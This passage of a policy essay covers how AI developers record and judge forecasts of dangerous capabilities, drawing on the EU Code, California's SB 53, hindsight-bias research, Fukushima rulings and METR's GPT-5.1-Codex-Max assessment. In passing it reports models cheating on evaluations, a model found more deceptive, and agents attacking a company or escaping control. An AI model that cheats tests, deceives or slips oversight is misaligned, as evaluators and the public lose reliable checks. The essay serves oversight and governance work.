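A Model Report is closer to a safety case. Before putting a model on the market, the developer has to give the AI Office a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions correspond to the assumptions that a safety case would list as essential to its argument, and several could serve directly as triggers. The report must also describe how the developer decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

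In another part of the report, the developer describes the techniques it intends to use over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones in their abilities and tendencies. The Code requires only a high-level description, without probabilities, so this part will usually be a scenario or a plan. It could still reveal an upcoming change in training method, which past trends would not show.

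The report has to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can help a reader understand the evaluation, but they would probably miss rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 4% of runs, about the share that METR's staff confirmed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the chance that all five samples show no cheating is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. The Code gives the AI Office the right to ask for more samples.

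A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example because one of the listed conditions has occurred. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before it puts the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. One exception is when the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed.

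OpenAI describes this duty more loosely. In its public framework, it promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, and it treats one as unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". That exception doesn't mention propensities or affordances. This could matter because a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi.

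A company's obligation to report starts when it plans to put a model on the market. A model that it uses only internally might therefore never have its own report, although METR's assessment was largely about harm that could happen before release.

### How long the records last

The Code requires signatories to keep their descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of their key decisions about risk, but the Code sets no separate period for these. A company should probably keep its forecasts for ten years, because a forecasting method that produces two results a year takes that long to produce 20.

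After a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the developer must send a first incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any patterns found in near misses.

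Developers can't leave documentation until something goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues point out that by the time a company notices an incident, information about what led up to it may already "be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Forecasts have the same problem, and hindsight makes it worse. Staff who remember being "fairly worried" in the spring may honestly disagree about whether that meant 5% or 40%.

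### Forecasting together

The Code lets signatories use aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that they produce with other companies. Pooling forecasts would help with the shortage of data. Five developers that each make two forecasts a year would have ten results a year to learn from, though the results would not be fully independent. Each developer would also learn about the others' unreleased models, if the others were willing to share that information.

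A pooled forecast could also hide the company that expects to reach a tier first, which is the one that matters most. Suppose five developers expect to reach a tier in 4, 12, 14, 15 and 18 months. The median of 14 months hides the developer that expects to get there in 4. Under the Code, each signatory reports on its own models, so a signatory should use a pooled estimate to correct its own forecast and should publish the earliest date alongside the median.

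A taskforce of signatories and the AI Office discusses how to apply the Code. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring after release, and clauses that let a company advance its models because a competitor might be deploying unsafe ones. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no decision about pooled forecasts. The AI Office said companies should use the competitor clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that relied on one would need to record what it believed about the competitor, since otherwise it could use the clause to excuse almost any missed limit.

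Another possible venue is a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form by early 2027, according to thezvi. A shared format for forecasts would be a fairly easy first standard, because companies could agree on it without agreeing on the numbers in the forecasts.

### What California adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic, one of the act's key requirements is to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A developer can meet this requirement without predicting when its models will become dangerous.

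The two versions of METR's template help to show that the forecasting duty came from the EU Code. The August 2025 version, based mainly on the Code, already had a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. When METR updated the template for SB 53 in November, it kept that section and added one on risk reports about internal use, where the Code's Model Reports leave a gap.

OpenAI uses one public document for both sets of rules. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the document, with justifications, within 30 days and to assess it at least every 12 months. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic argues that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. A company can still change its framework, but readers can compare the old version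 with the new one. A forecast or trigger that appears only in a voluntary policy has less protection, so it is worth checking which document contains it.

### Records inside the company

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning would make named people responsible for a safety case. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家 (ITHome), several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers running the training would be accountable for the safety case and any incident response, including in their performance reviews.

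A veto helps only if the person who holds it knows about the doubts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that a run will pass the limit, and the team's median is 3%. If the safety case includes only the median, three executives could each approve the run without learning that anyone disagreed. Everyone with a veto should therefore see the dissenting forecast and the reason for it, and each should record why they let the run continue.

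The guidelines also recommend tamper-proof storage for AI agents' transcripts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the example of write-once accounts, where nobody can change a file after saving it. Storing forecasts this way would also be useful, and they take up far less space than transcripts.

OpenAI also proposes that developers be able to find everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating training data or scoring other models. This would help a safety case too. If a company learns in October that a model it used in June was unreliable, it needs to know which evaluations that model graded and which forecasts used the scores.

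By 18 November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Each review is a natural point to save the current forecast and start a new one.

### Dates and redactions in outside reports

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses agents inside four AI companies, is a good example of how to date a claim. It gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026, and its conclusions are about the agents the companies had at that time. With a four-month doubling time, a model line's time horizon would be about 40% longer two months after the window closed. Readers can't allow for this growth if they have only the publication date.

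METR also states at the start of the report that, except where noted, it removed no further information that was important to its conclusions. This helps readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a redaction conceals a trade secret or the main reason to worry. But METR decided what counted as important. It acknowledges that it left out some interesting supporting details without explicitly noting it, and that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

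The companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike OpenAI in November 2025. But they could leave the project without announcement at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. METR could fix this by naming the participants at the start.

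Apollo Research negotiated different terms for its work at OpenAI, where a team of six will spend four months. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which seems better than a general statement because readers learn which conclusions have lost their support. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

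### Secrecy and candour

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a forecast can reveal a company's release plans and a precise description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Under the Code, the AI Office therefore gets more information than the public, subject to the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The Code also recognises that what companies tell the Office about future developments may change, which should make it easier for them to submit honest estimates that may turn out to be wrong.

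A developer can also commit publicly to a secret forecast with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can check that it produces the code, but finding a different file that produces the same code is practically impossible. The developer publishes the code on the day of the forecast and the file a year later, and readers can confirm that nobody changed the file in between. The file should include random text, because otherwise someone could guess its contents and test each guess against the code. The developer should also number its forecasts, so that it can't commit to ten predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

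Hashing protects secrets for a while, but it doesn't make people more willing to write down what they think. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A forecaster who had written in May that agents had a 20% chance of escaping that summer might expect the sentence to be quoted in court as proof that the company knew. Writing "very low" instead would be safer but much less useful. Performance reviews could make this worse if managers see every recorded doubt as counting against them.

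Writing less is also risky, because a company with no records will struggle to show that it took care. A written forecast of 20% looks much better if the company responded with a tested fallback than if everyone ignored it. But this may not reassure the forecaster, who usually doesn't control what the company does next.

Regulators could help by treating a recorded doubt as evidence of care. The Code already does this for incidents by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 makes an exception for some statements made in good faith. Any such protection should cover the estimate but not the decision that followed. Otherwise a company could write down a serious danger, do nothing about it, and claim protection for being honest.

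Employees also need a way to report a forecast that somebody has suppressed. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include a ban on retaliation against people who give the authorities information about severe risks. According to a statement in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of texts about the law, current legal protection for whistleblowers is too limited, and the AI Office should set up a dedicated channel that allows anonymous communication. Inside a company, dissenting forecasters could submit their numbers under a code name, with the key held by someone outside their chain of command, though this may do little to hide their identity in a team of five.

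### A forecast record, filled in

The record below documents the forecast sketched earlier for a developer in OpenAI's position. The forecasters, their probabilities and the trigger are invented, but the measurements and the later results come from METR.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | On 15 May 2026, will any of the developer's models, released or internal, have a 50% time horizon above 20 hours? Measured with METR's November 2025 tasks, with cheating counted as failure |
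| Date of forecast | 20 November 2025 |
| Data | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 2 hours 42 minutes, interval 75 to 350 minutes. Past doubling times of about four and seven months |
| Method | Extend both trends to 15 May (7.4 and 4.8 hours), set the median between them, and widen the range for a trend break |
| Probability | 50% above 6 hours, 5% above 15 hours, 2% above 20 hours |
| Dissent | One forecaster of five thinks horizons now double every three months: 50% above 10 hours, 10% above 20 hours |
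| Limit | 20 hours |
| Trigger | Any checkpoint above 8 hours before 1 March 2026. Training of more capable models then stops until the developer has re-examined the case |
| Owner | Head of the forecasting team, who has no role in the training run and reports to everyone with a veto |
| Later result | Released models: highest published value 5.9 hours, for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4: 5.7 hours, or 13 if cheating counts as success. Internal models: nothing published. Answer: undetermined |

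The released models came very close to the team's median, but that isn't enough to mark the forecast as correct, because the question also included internal models. If OpenAI's best internal model was two months ahead of GPT-5.2, and horizons were doubling every four months, its horizon would have been about 8.3 hours. That might have set off the trigger, but the published results couldn't show whether it did. A real developer could measure its internal models, so the record should name who will measure them and when the result is due.

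The question also had no rule for what to do if METR replaced its tasks. METR replaced them in January, so the 5.9 hours comes from a different test than the one in the forecast.

The dissenter's median was about 0.8 doublings above the published value, while the team's was almost exactly right. Dropping the dissenter from the next forecast would still be a mistake, because this is one result, for released models only, and the dissenter's three-month doubling time is very close to METR's later figure of 89 days.

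## Judging a forecast before and after the outcome is known

In that invented record, the team's median was accurate, but that doesn't show that the team reasoned better than the dissenter. The median's accuracy is even weaker evidence about whether the developer should have relied on the forecast.

Once the outcome is known, a reviewer has to establish separately whether the forecast came true, whether the method was sound, whether relying on the forecast was reasonable, and whether harm followed. The answers can differ. Suppose a developer uses a well-tested method to set a 97.5% upper bound, keeps a tested fallback, and then trains a model that exceeds the bound. The forecast failed, but the method may be sound, the decision to rely on it was reasonable, and the fallback prevented harm. Another developer could guess correctly and still have its model weights stolen because it neglected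 security.

Whether a decision was reasonable depends only on what people knew or could reasonably have known at the time, so a reviewer can judge it ex ante, before the outcome is known. The reviewer can tell only afterwards, or ex post, whether the forecast came true and whether harm followed. Judging the method takes both kinds of assessment, because a reviewer can inspect the reasoning at the start but needs a series of results to measure the errors.

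Good and bad decisions can each end well or badly.

| | Nothing goes wrong | Serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable decision | A developer holds a training run until its monitoring passes a test. The monitoring later catches an escape attempt. | A developer takes the same care, but its model escapes through a flaw that no tester or outside expert had found. |
| Reckless decision | Staff leave an untested agent running all weekend with open internet access, because a demonstration is due on Monday. It does nothing except its task. | Staff do the same a month later, and the agent breaks into another company. |

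A reckless decision is easiest to miss when no harm follows. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. If a reckless practice has a 2% chance of causing harm each time, staff can repeat it 34 times and still have slightly better than even odds of causing no harm. By then they may think of it as normal.

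### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that gave one of the four as the true outcome. For most of this second group, that sentence was false.

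In one group of students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57%. This effect, called hindsight bias, appeared in all 24 comparisons of this kind, and reading an ending made the reported outcome seem 10.8 percentage points more likely on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

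Fischhoff then asked another 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and the effect shrank only to 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess how students who hadn't been told the ending had answered, the effect was still 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The wider literature gives more support for the bias. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, draws on two reviews, of 122 and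 95 studies, and treats the bias as real but far from always decisive. Its size probably depends a lot on the task, so a reviewer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 10 points.

Outcome bias is a separate effect, in which people rate a decision as worse because it ended badly, even when they know exactly how likely the bad outcome was. Baron and Hershey asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Seven of the last eight students said outcomes should not affect their ratings, but those seven showed the bias too.

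The researchers found the same thing with simple gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision-maker of hiding anything. Forty students rated the choice of a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, using a scale from −30 to 30. They rated choosing the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated taking the $200 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

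This result has held up better. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effects ranged from 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. In that study, some students remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it, which would have hidden part of the bias.

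The experiment closest to a dispute over a safety case is in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Stanford students heard evidence about whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter, in case ice and debris collected under it and caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so hiring one made sense if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the 25 students who heard this as a planning question, 24% would have hired the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable. The judge warned some of these 51 about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but 56% of those warned still held the city liable.

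The study was small, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Still, most of the students in the trial condemned a choice that three quarters of the planners had made. The gap could be wider after a disaster, because Bigus and Georgiou report that hindsight bias in negligence cases grows with the severity of the harm.

### Reviewing an incident without knowing the ending

Warning reviewers about hindsight does little, so it is better to keep the outcome from them until they have formed a view. A review could work like this:

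1. Someone outside the review assembles the record as it stood on the day of the decision, including the forecast, any dissent, the test results and the options available.
2. Each reviewer privately writes down the chance that the forecast will fail, and whether they would have gone ahead.
3. The organiser reveals what happened.
4. Reviewers can add criticisms, but mark them as written after they knew the outcome.

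Assembling the record can reintroduce hindsight, because the person doing it usually knows which warning turned out to matter. If that person sends reviewers only ten of four hundred messages, a single worried message among the ten looks like a clear signal. Reviewers should therefore get either the whole set or a random sample drawn by someone else.

Reviewers can recognise a famous accident even with the names removed, as nearly all qualified reviewers in 2026 would recognise the Hugging Face attack. Reviewers who already know the outcome can at least write out specific ways in which events could have gone differently. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in experiments where this kind of exercise reduced hindsight bias, people had to state reasons, whereas their own mock jurors only had to imagine alternatives.

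A developer can avoid most hindsight bias by having people grade decisions before anyone knows the outcome. Each quarter, an outside panel could take a random sample of current forecasts and record which ones it would rely on. The sample would also include some cases where no incident followed, which incident reviews never cover.

Outcomes are still useful evidence when reviewers can't establish what the decision-maker knew. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses a case in which an American police officer shot a driver and said the man had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon. Most of the judges thought the jury should not hear that the driver was in fact unarmed, because the officer couldn't have known it. The dissenters thought this fact could help the jury decide whether the driver had really made such a movement.

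The dissenters' point also applies to AI developers. If a company told evaluators that it had no better way of running its model, and the model performed far better a week after release, reviewers would have good reason to doubt the company's statement. The outcome is evidence about whether the company had a better way at the time of the decision. It would be much less useful if reviewers already had a full and trustworthy record from that time.

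### Four legal standards

Courts usually judge decisions only after something has gone wrong. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) give the example of L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed about 300 people in 2009. A court convicted a group of scientists and a former official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced them to six years in prison. Bernstein and colleagues see hindsight bias in the verdict. But the prosecution also accused the group of giving false reassurance, which can be wrong given what was known at the time, even if nobody could have predicted the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence.

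The law has several ways of dealing with a failed forecast, and they protect different people.

| Standard | When a failed forecast can lead to liability |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm followed because someone took less than reasonable care, given what they should have known |
| Strict liability | The activity caused harm, however careful the operator was |
| California's SB 53 | A statement about catastrophic risk was materially false or misleading, and was either dishonest or unreasonable |
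| US securities law | A forecast misled investors, came without meaningful warnings, and the speaker knew it was false or misleading |

For negligence, American lawyers often use a formula by the judge Learned Hand. As Kamin and Rachlinski explain it, someone who skips a precaution may be liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $200 million and would prevent a theft that would do $10 billion of damage. The delay is worth it if the chance of theft is above 2%. A forecast of 1% would justify going ahead and a forecast of 3% would not, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer the lower number. The court then has to decide what number a reasonable developer would have reached, which is the task the mock jurors found so difficult.

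Strict liability avoids this question. Victims have to show that the activity harmed them, but not what the operator knew. Legislators tend to use it for unusually dangerous activities, including nuclear power in many countries.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who honestly believes a forecast but never checked it may have acted in good faith, but will struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a court could still find a developer negligent for deciding to train a model without safeguards.

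The bill's penalties are fairly mild. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is much less than a long delay to a frontier training run would cost. The amendments also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The state is therefore less likely to learn of a reckless act that causes no harm, which gives the law some outcome bias.

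American securities law is much more forgiving. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies when investors sue over forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection has exceptions, including for a company's first sale of shares to the public.

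Suppose a developer spends an afternoon on a careless analysis, then announces that none of its models will be dangerous for six months. The securities rule would probably protect it from investors' claims, because carelessness isn't actual knowledge, but SB 53 probably wouldn't protect it. The difference makes sense because investors choose to take a risk in the hope of profit, while most people a catastrophe would harm haven't chosen the risk.

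### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi accident led courts to judge the same warnings in several different ways.

In 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench. It concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along a stretch that included the sea off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole stretch and about 6% for any particular section. The following year it graded its confidence in these conclusions as C, or somewhat low.

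In 2008 engineers working for the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO's official estimate of the highest tsunami was 5.7 metres. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question first. TEPCO built no wall while it waited. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, and the tsunami flooded the plant four days later.

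The executives said they had not considered the assessment reliable enough to act on. No recorded precedent off Fukushima supported it, and the engineering society's existing method gave a much lower wave height. The lawyers who prosecuted them argued that TEPCO had put off the work because it was expensive and because the company feared having to stop the reactors. An earthquake in 2007 had already shut its largest plant. Both explanations could be partly true, since people tend to examine a warning more sceptically when acting on it would be expensive.

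The 2008 estimate looks better in hindsight than it was. The water reached roughly the height the engineers had calculated, but the earthquake that caused it was much larger than the one they had modelled, so the match was partly a coincidence.

| Question | Court | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Were three former executives criminally negligent? | Tokyo District Court, 2019. The Supreme Court ended the case in 2025 | No. The assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant |
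| Did four former executives owe TEPCO for its losses? | Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Yes, about 13.3 trillion yen. They should have had key buildings made watertight |
| The same question on appeal | Tokyo High Court, 2025 | No. They could not have been expected to foresee the danger clearly enough |
| Did the state owe residents compensation for failing to order protection? | Supreme Court, 2022 | No. A wall designed for the estimated wave would probably not have stopped the real one |

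TEPCO itself had to compensate residents anyway, because Japan's nuclear liability law doesn't require them to prove fault.

The courts disagreed partly because criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil ones, but they were also considering different precautions. The criminal court asked whether the warning was strong enough to require a shutdown, which would have been extremely expensive. The civil court that found the executives liable asked whether it was strong enough to require watertight doors. The doors would have been far less expensive (a smaller *B* in Hand's formula), so a much weaker warning would have been enough to require them.

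A 6% chance in 30 years is roughly 0.2% a year. If one in three such earthquakes would have flooded the plant, and the loss was 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss is about 9 billion yen a year. A wall costing tens of billions of yen would then, on average, recover its cost within a decade or so. But the one-in-three figure is invented, and the size of the loss was known only afterwards. If a manager in 2008 had expected a tenth of that loss, the case for the wall would have been weak, though watertight doors might still have been good value.

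Another company, Japan Atomic Power, did act on an uncertain estimate. It raised the wall protecting the seawater pumps at its Tokai Daini plant to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. In 2011 a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived before workers had finished sealing the wall. The wave knocked out one pump, but the plant kept enough cooling to shut down safely.

### Was it reasonable to rely on METR's argument?

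The same approach works for METR's assessment of November 2025. A fair judgement has to start with what people could have known at the time.

| Fact | Who could have known it in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| The model's measured time horizon, and how uncertain it was | METR and its readers |
| Horizons may have been growing faster since 2024 | METR and its readers |
| The test had few tasks long enough to recognise a 20-hour model | METR and its readers |
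| OpenAI's unreleased models and training plans | OpenAI, and METR only as far as OpenAI told it |
| A rough probability that the trend would break | Nobody for certain, but METR could have asked forecasters |
| The mistake in METR's curve-fitting | METR, if it had found the mistake earlier than March |
| The 89-day doubling time | Nobody yet, because it came from a larger set of tasks |
| The Hugging Face attack | Nobody |

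There were good reasons to rely on the argument. The model looked like a mild improvement on GPT-5, which was already in public use, and METR had found no important change in its architecture, its training incentives, or the tools and access it had. METR had also checked for underestimation without changing its conclusion, and its worst-case estimate was still somewhat below 20 hours. It published its assumptions, so readers could discount any they distrusted. Few developers had offered anything as open to criticism, and ignoring the assessment would have left people with less information.

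The case against is that METR had told readers what would follow if the trend held, but not how likely that was. The 20-hour limit was largely a judgement, and several essential facts came from OpenAI, which stood to gain from a favourable conclusion. An AI takeover would be so harmful that even a small probability that the argument was wrong would justify expensive precautions.

Whether it was reasonable to rely on METR's argument depends on the decision. It was reasonable when deciding whether to release GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at least for the dangers METR examined, because that decision depended mainly on the finished model. It was also reasonable when planning the following months, provided that somebody tested each new model and was prepared to change the plan. It would not have been reasonable to spend six months training much stronger models without monitoring or a fallback because METR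 had called the risk "very low". METR did not recommend doing so, and its own warnings about trend breaks were a reason not to.

That verdict would have been the same in December 2025. Leaving out the probability was equally serious whatever the outcome, and METR could have corrected it by asking a few forecasters. If GPT-5.4 had measured 25 hours in April, critics would have called the omission an obvious blunder. It may now look like a technicality because OpenAI's released models stayed well below the bound.

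It would be unfair to count the Hugging Face attack as a failure of the forecast, because it happened in July 2026, about two months after the forecast period ended, and breaking into a company is not the same as rogue replication. But METR had also argued that agents would need to be far more reliable to operate against people trying to stop them, and anyone who repeats that argument after the attack should explain how it fits with what the agents did.

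### Two objections

Critics worry that ex ante standards reward ignorance, because a developer that never looks for a danger can truthfully say it didn't know. This is why the standard includes what people could reasonably have known. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard forecasts of bad weather and could have sheltered. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Learned Hand's court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't defend leaving out the probability of a trend break just because its rivals leave it out too.

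Judging a forecast by what the developer "could reasonably have known" only partly protects against hindsight bias. After an accident, the check that would have revealed the danger looks like one that any competent person would have made. A developer can limit this bias by listing in advance the checks it will make and those it will skip, with reasons. Reviewers can then ask whether the list was sensible when the developer wrote it.

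One objection to ex post standards, which judge a decision by its outcome, is that they punish bad luck. If two developers take equal care and only one has an accident, blaming that one more seems unfair. Baron and Hershey mention a possible defence: when nobody can find out what someone knew, the severity of the harm can be a clue to how careless they were. This defence gets weaker as better records show what people knew at the time.

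Making the unlucky developer pay is easier to justify than blaming it. The victims were unlucky too, and the developer chose the activity and expected to profit from it. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, because it must pay even for harms it didn't foresee. But this works only if the developer can pay. TEPCO needed enormous financial support from the Japanese state, and 13.3 trillion yen was more than any four people could have paid. The worst harms from AI might leave nobody to compensate. Liability therefore needs to be backed by compulsory insurance or reserves, and by rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

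Most of the conflict goes away if each standard is used for a different purpose. Ex ante standards suit blame, including punishment and dismissal. Ex post standards suit compensation. They also suit correction, because a method that keeps missing needs fixing even if nobody was at fault. Reviewers could conclude that the staff acted reasonably, that the company owes its victims money, and that it must stop using the forecasting method. Keeping blame out of the last two findings may make people more willing to report misses.

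Even when the question is who to blame, a reasonable decision doesn't stay reasonable indefinitely. The securities Act creates no duty to update a forecast, but a safety case has to be updated because people continue to depend on it. Someone with a duty to keep looking makes a new decision each time they carry on after new evidence arrives. Asking for a study in July 2008 may have been defensible. By the end of that year, TEPCO also had calculations of a wave of about 9 metres, based on research into a tsunami in the year 869. Such a wave would have been below the level of the reactor buildings but well above the seawater pumps. Waiting through 2009 and 2010 with no interim protection is much harder to defend than the original request.

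METR's forecast also needed reassessing before it expired. In late January 2026, METR published the 89-day doubling time. At that rate, time horizons would pass the 20-hour limit within the six months if the model's true horizon was at the top of METR's interval. A developer still relying on the November conclusion in February therefore had to redo the calculation, and not doing so would have been careless even if every model stayed below the limit.
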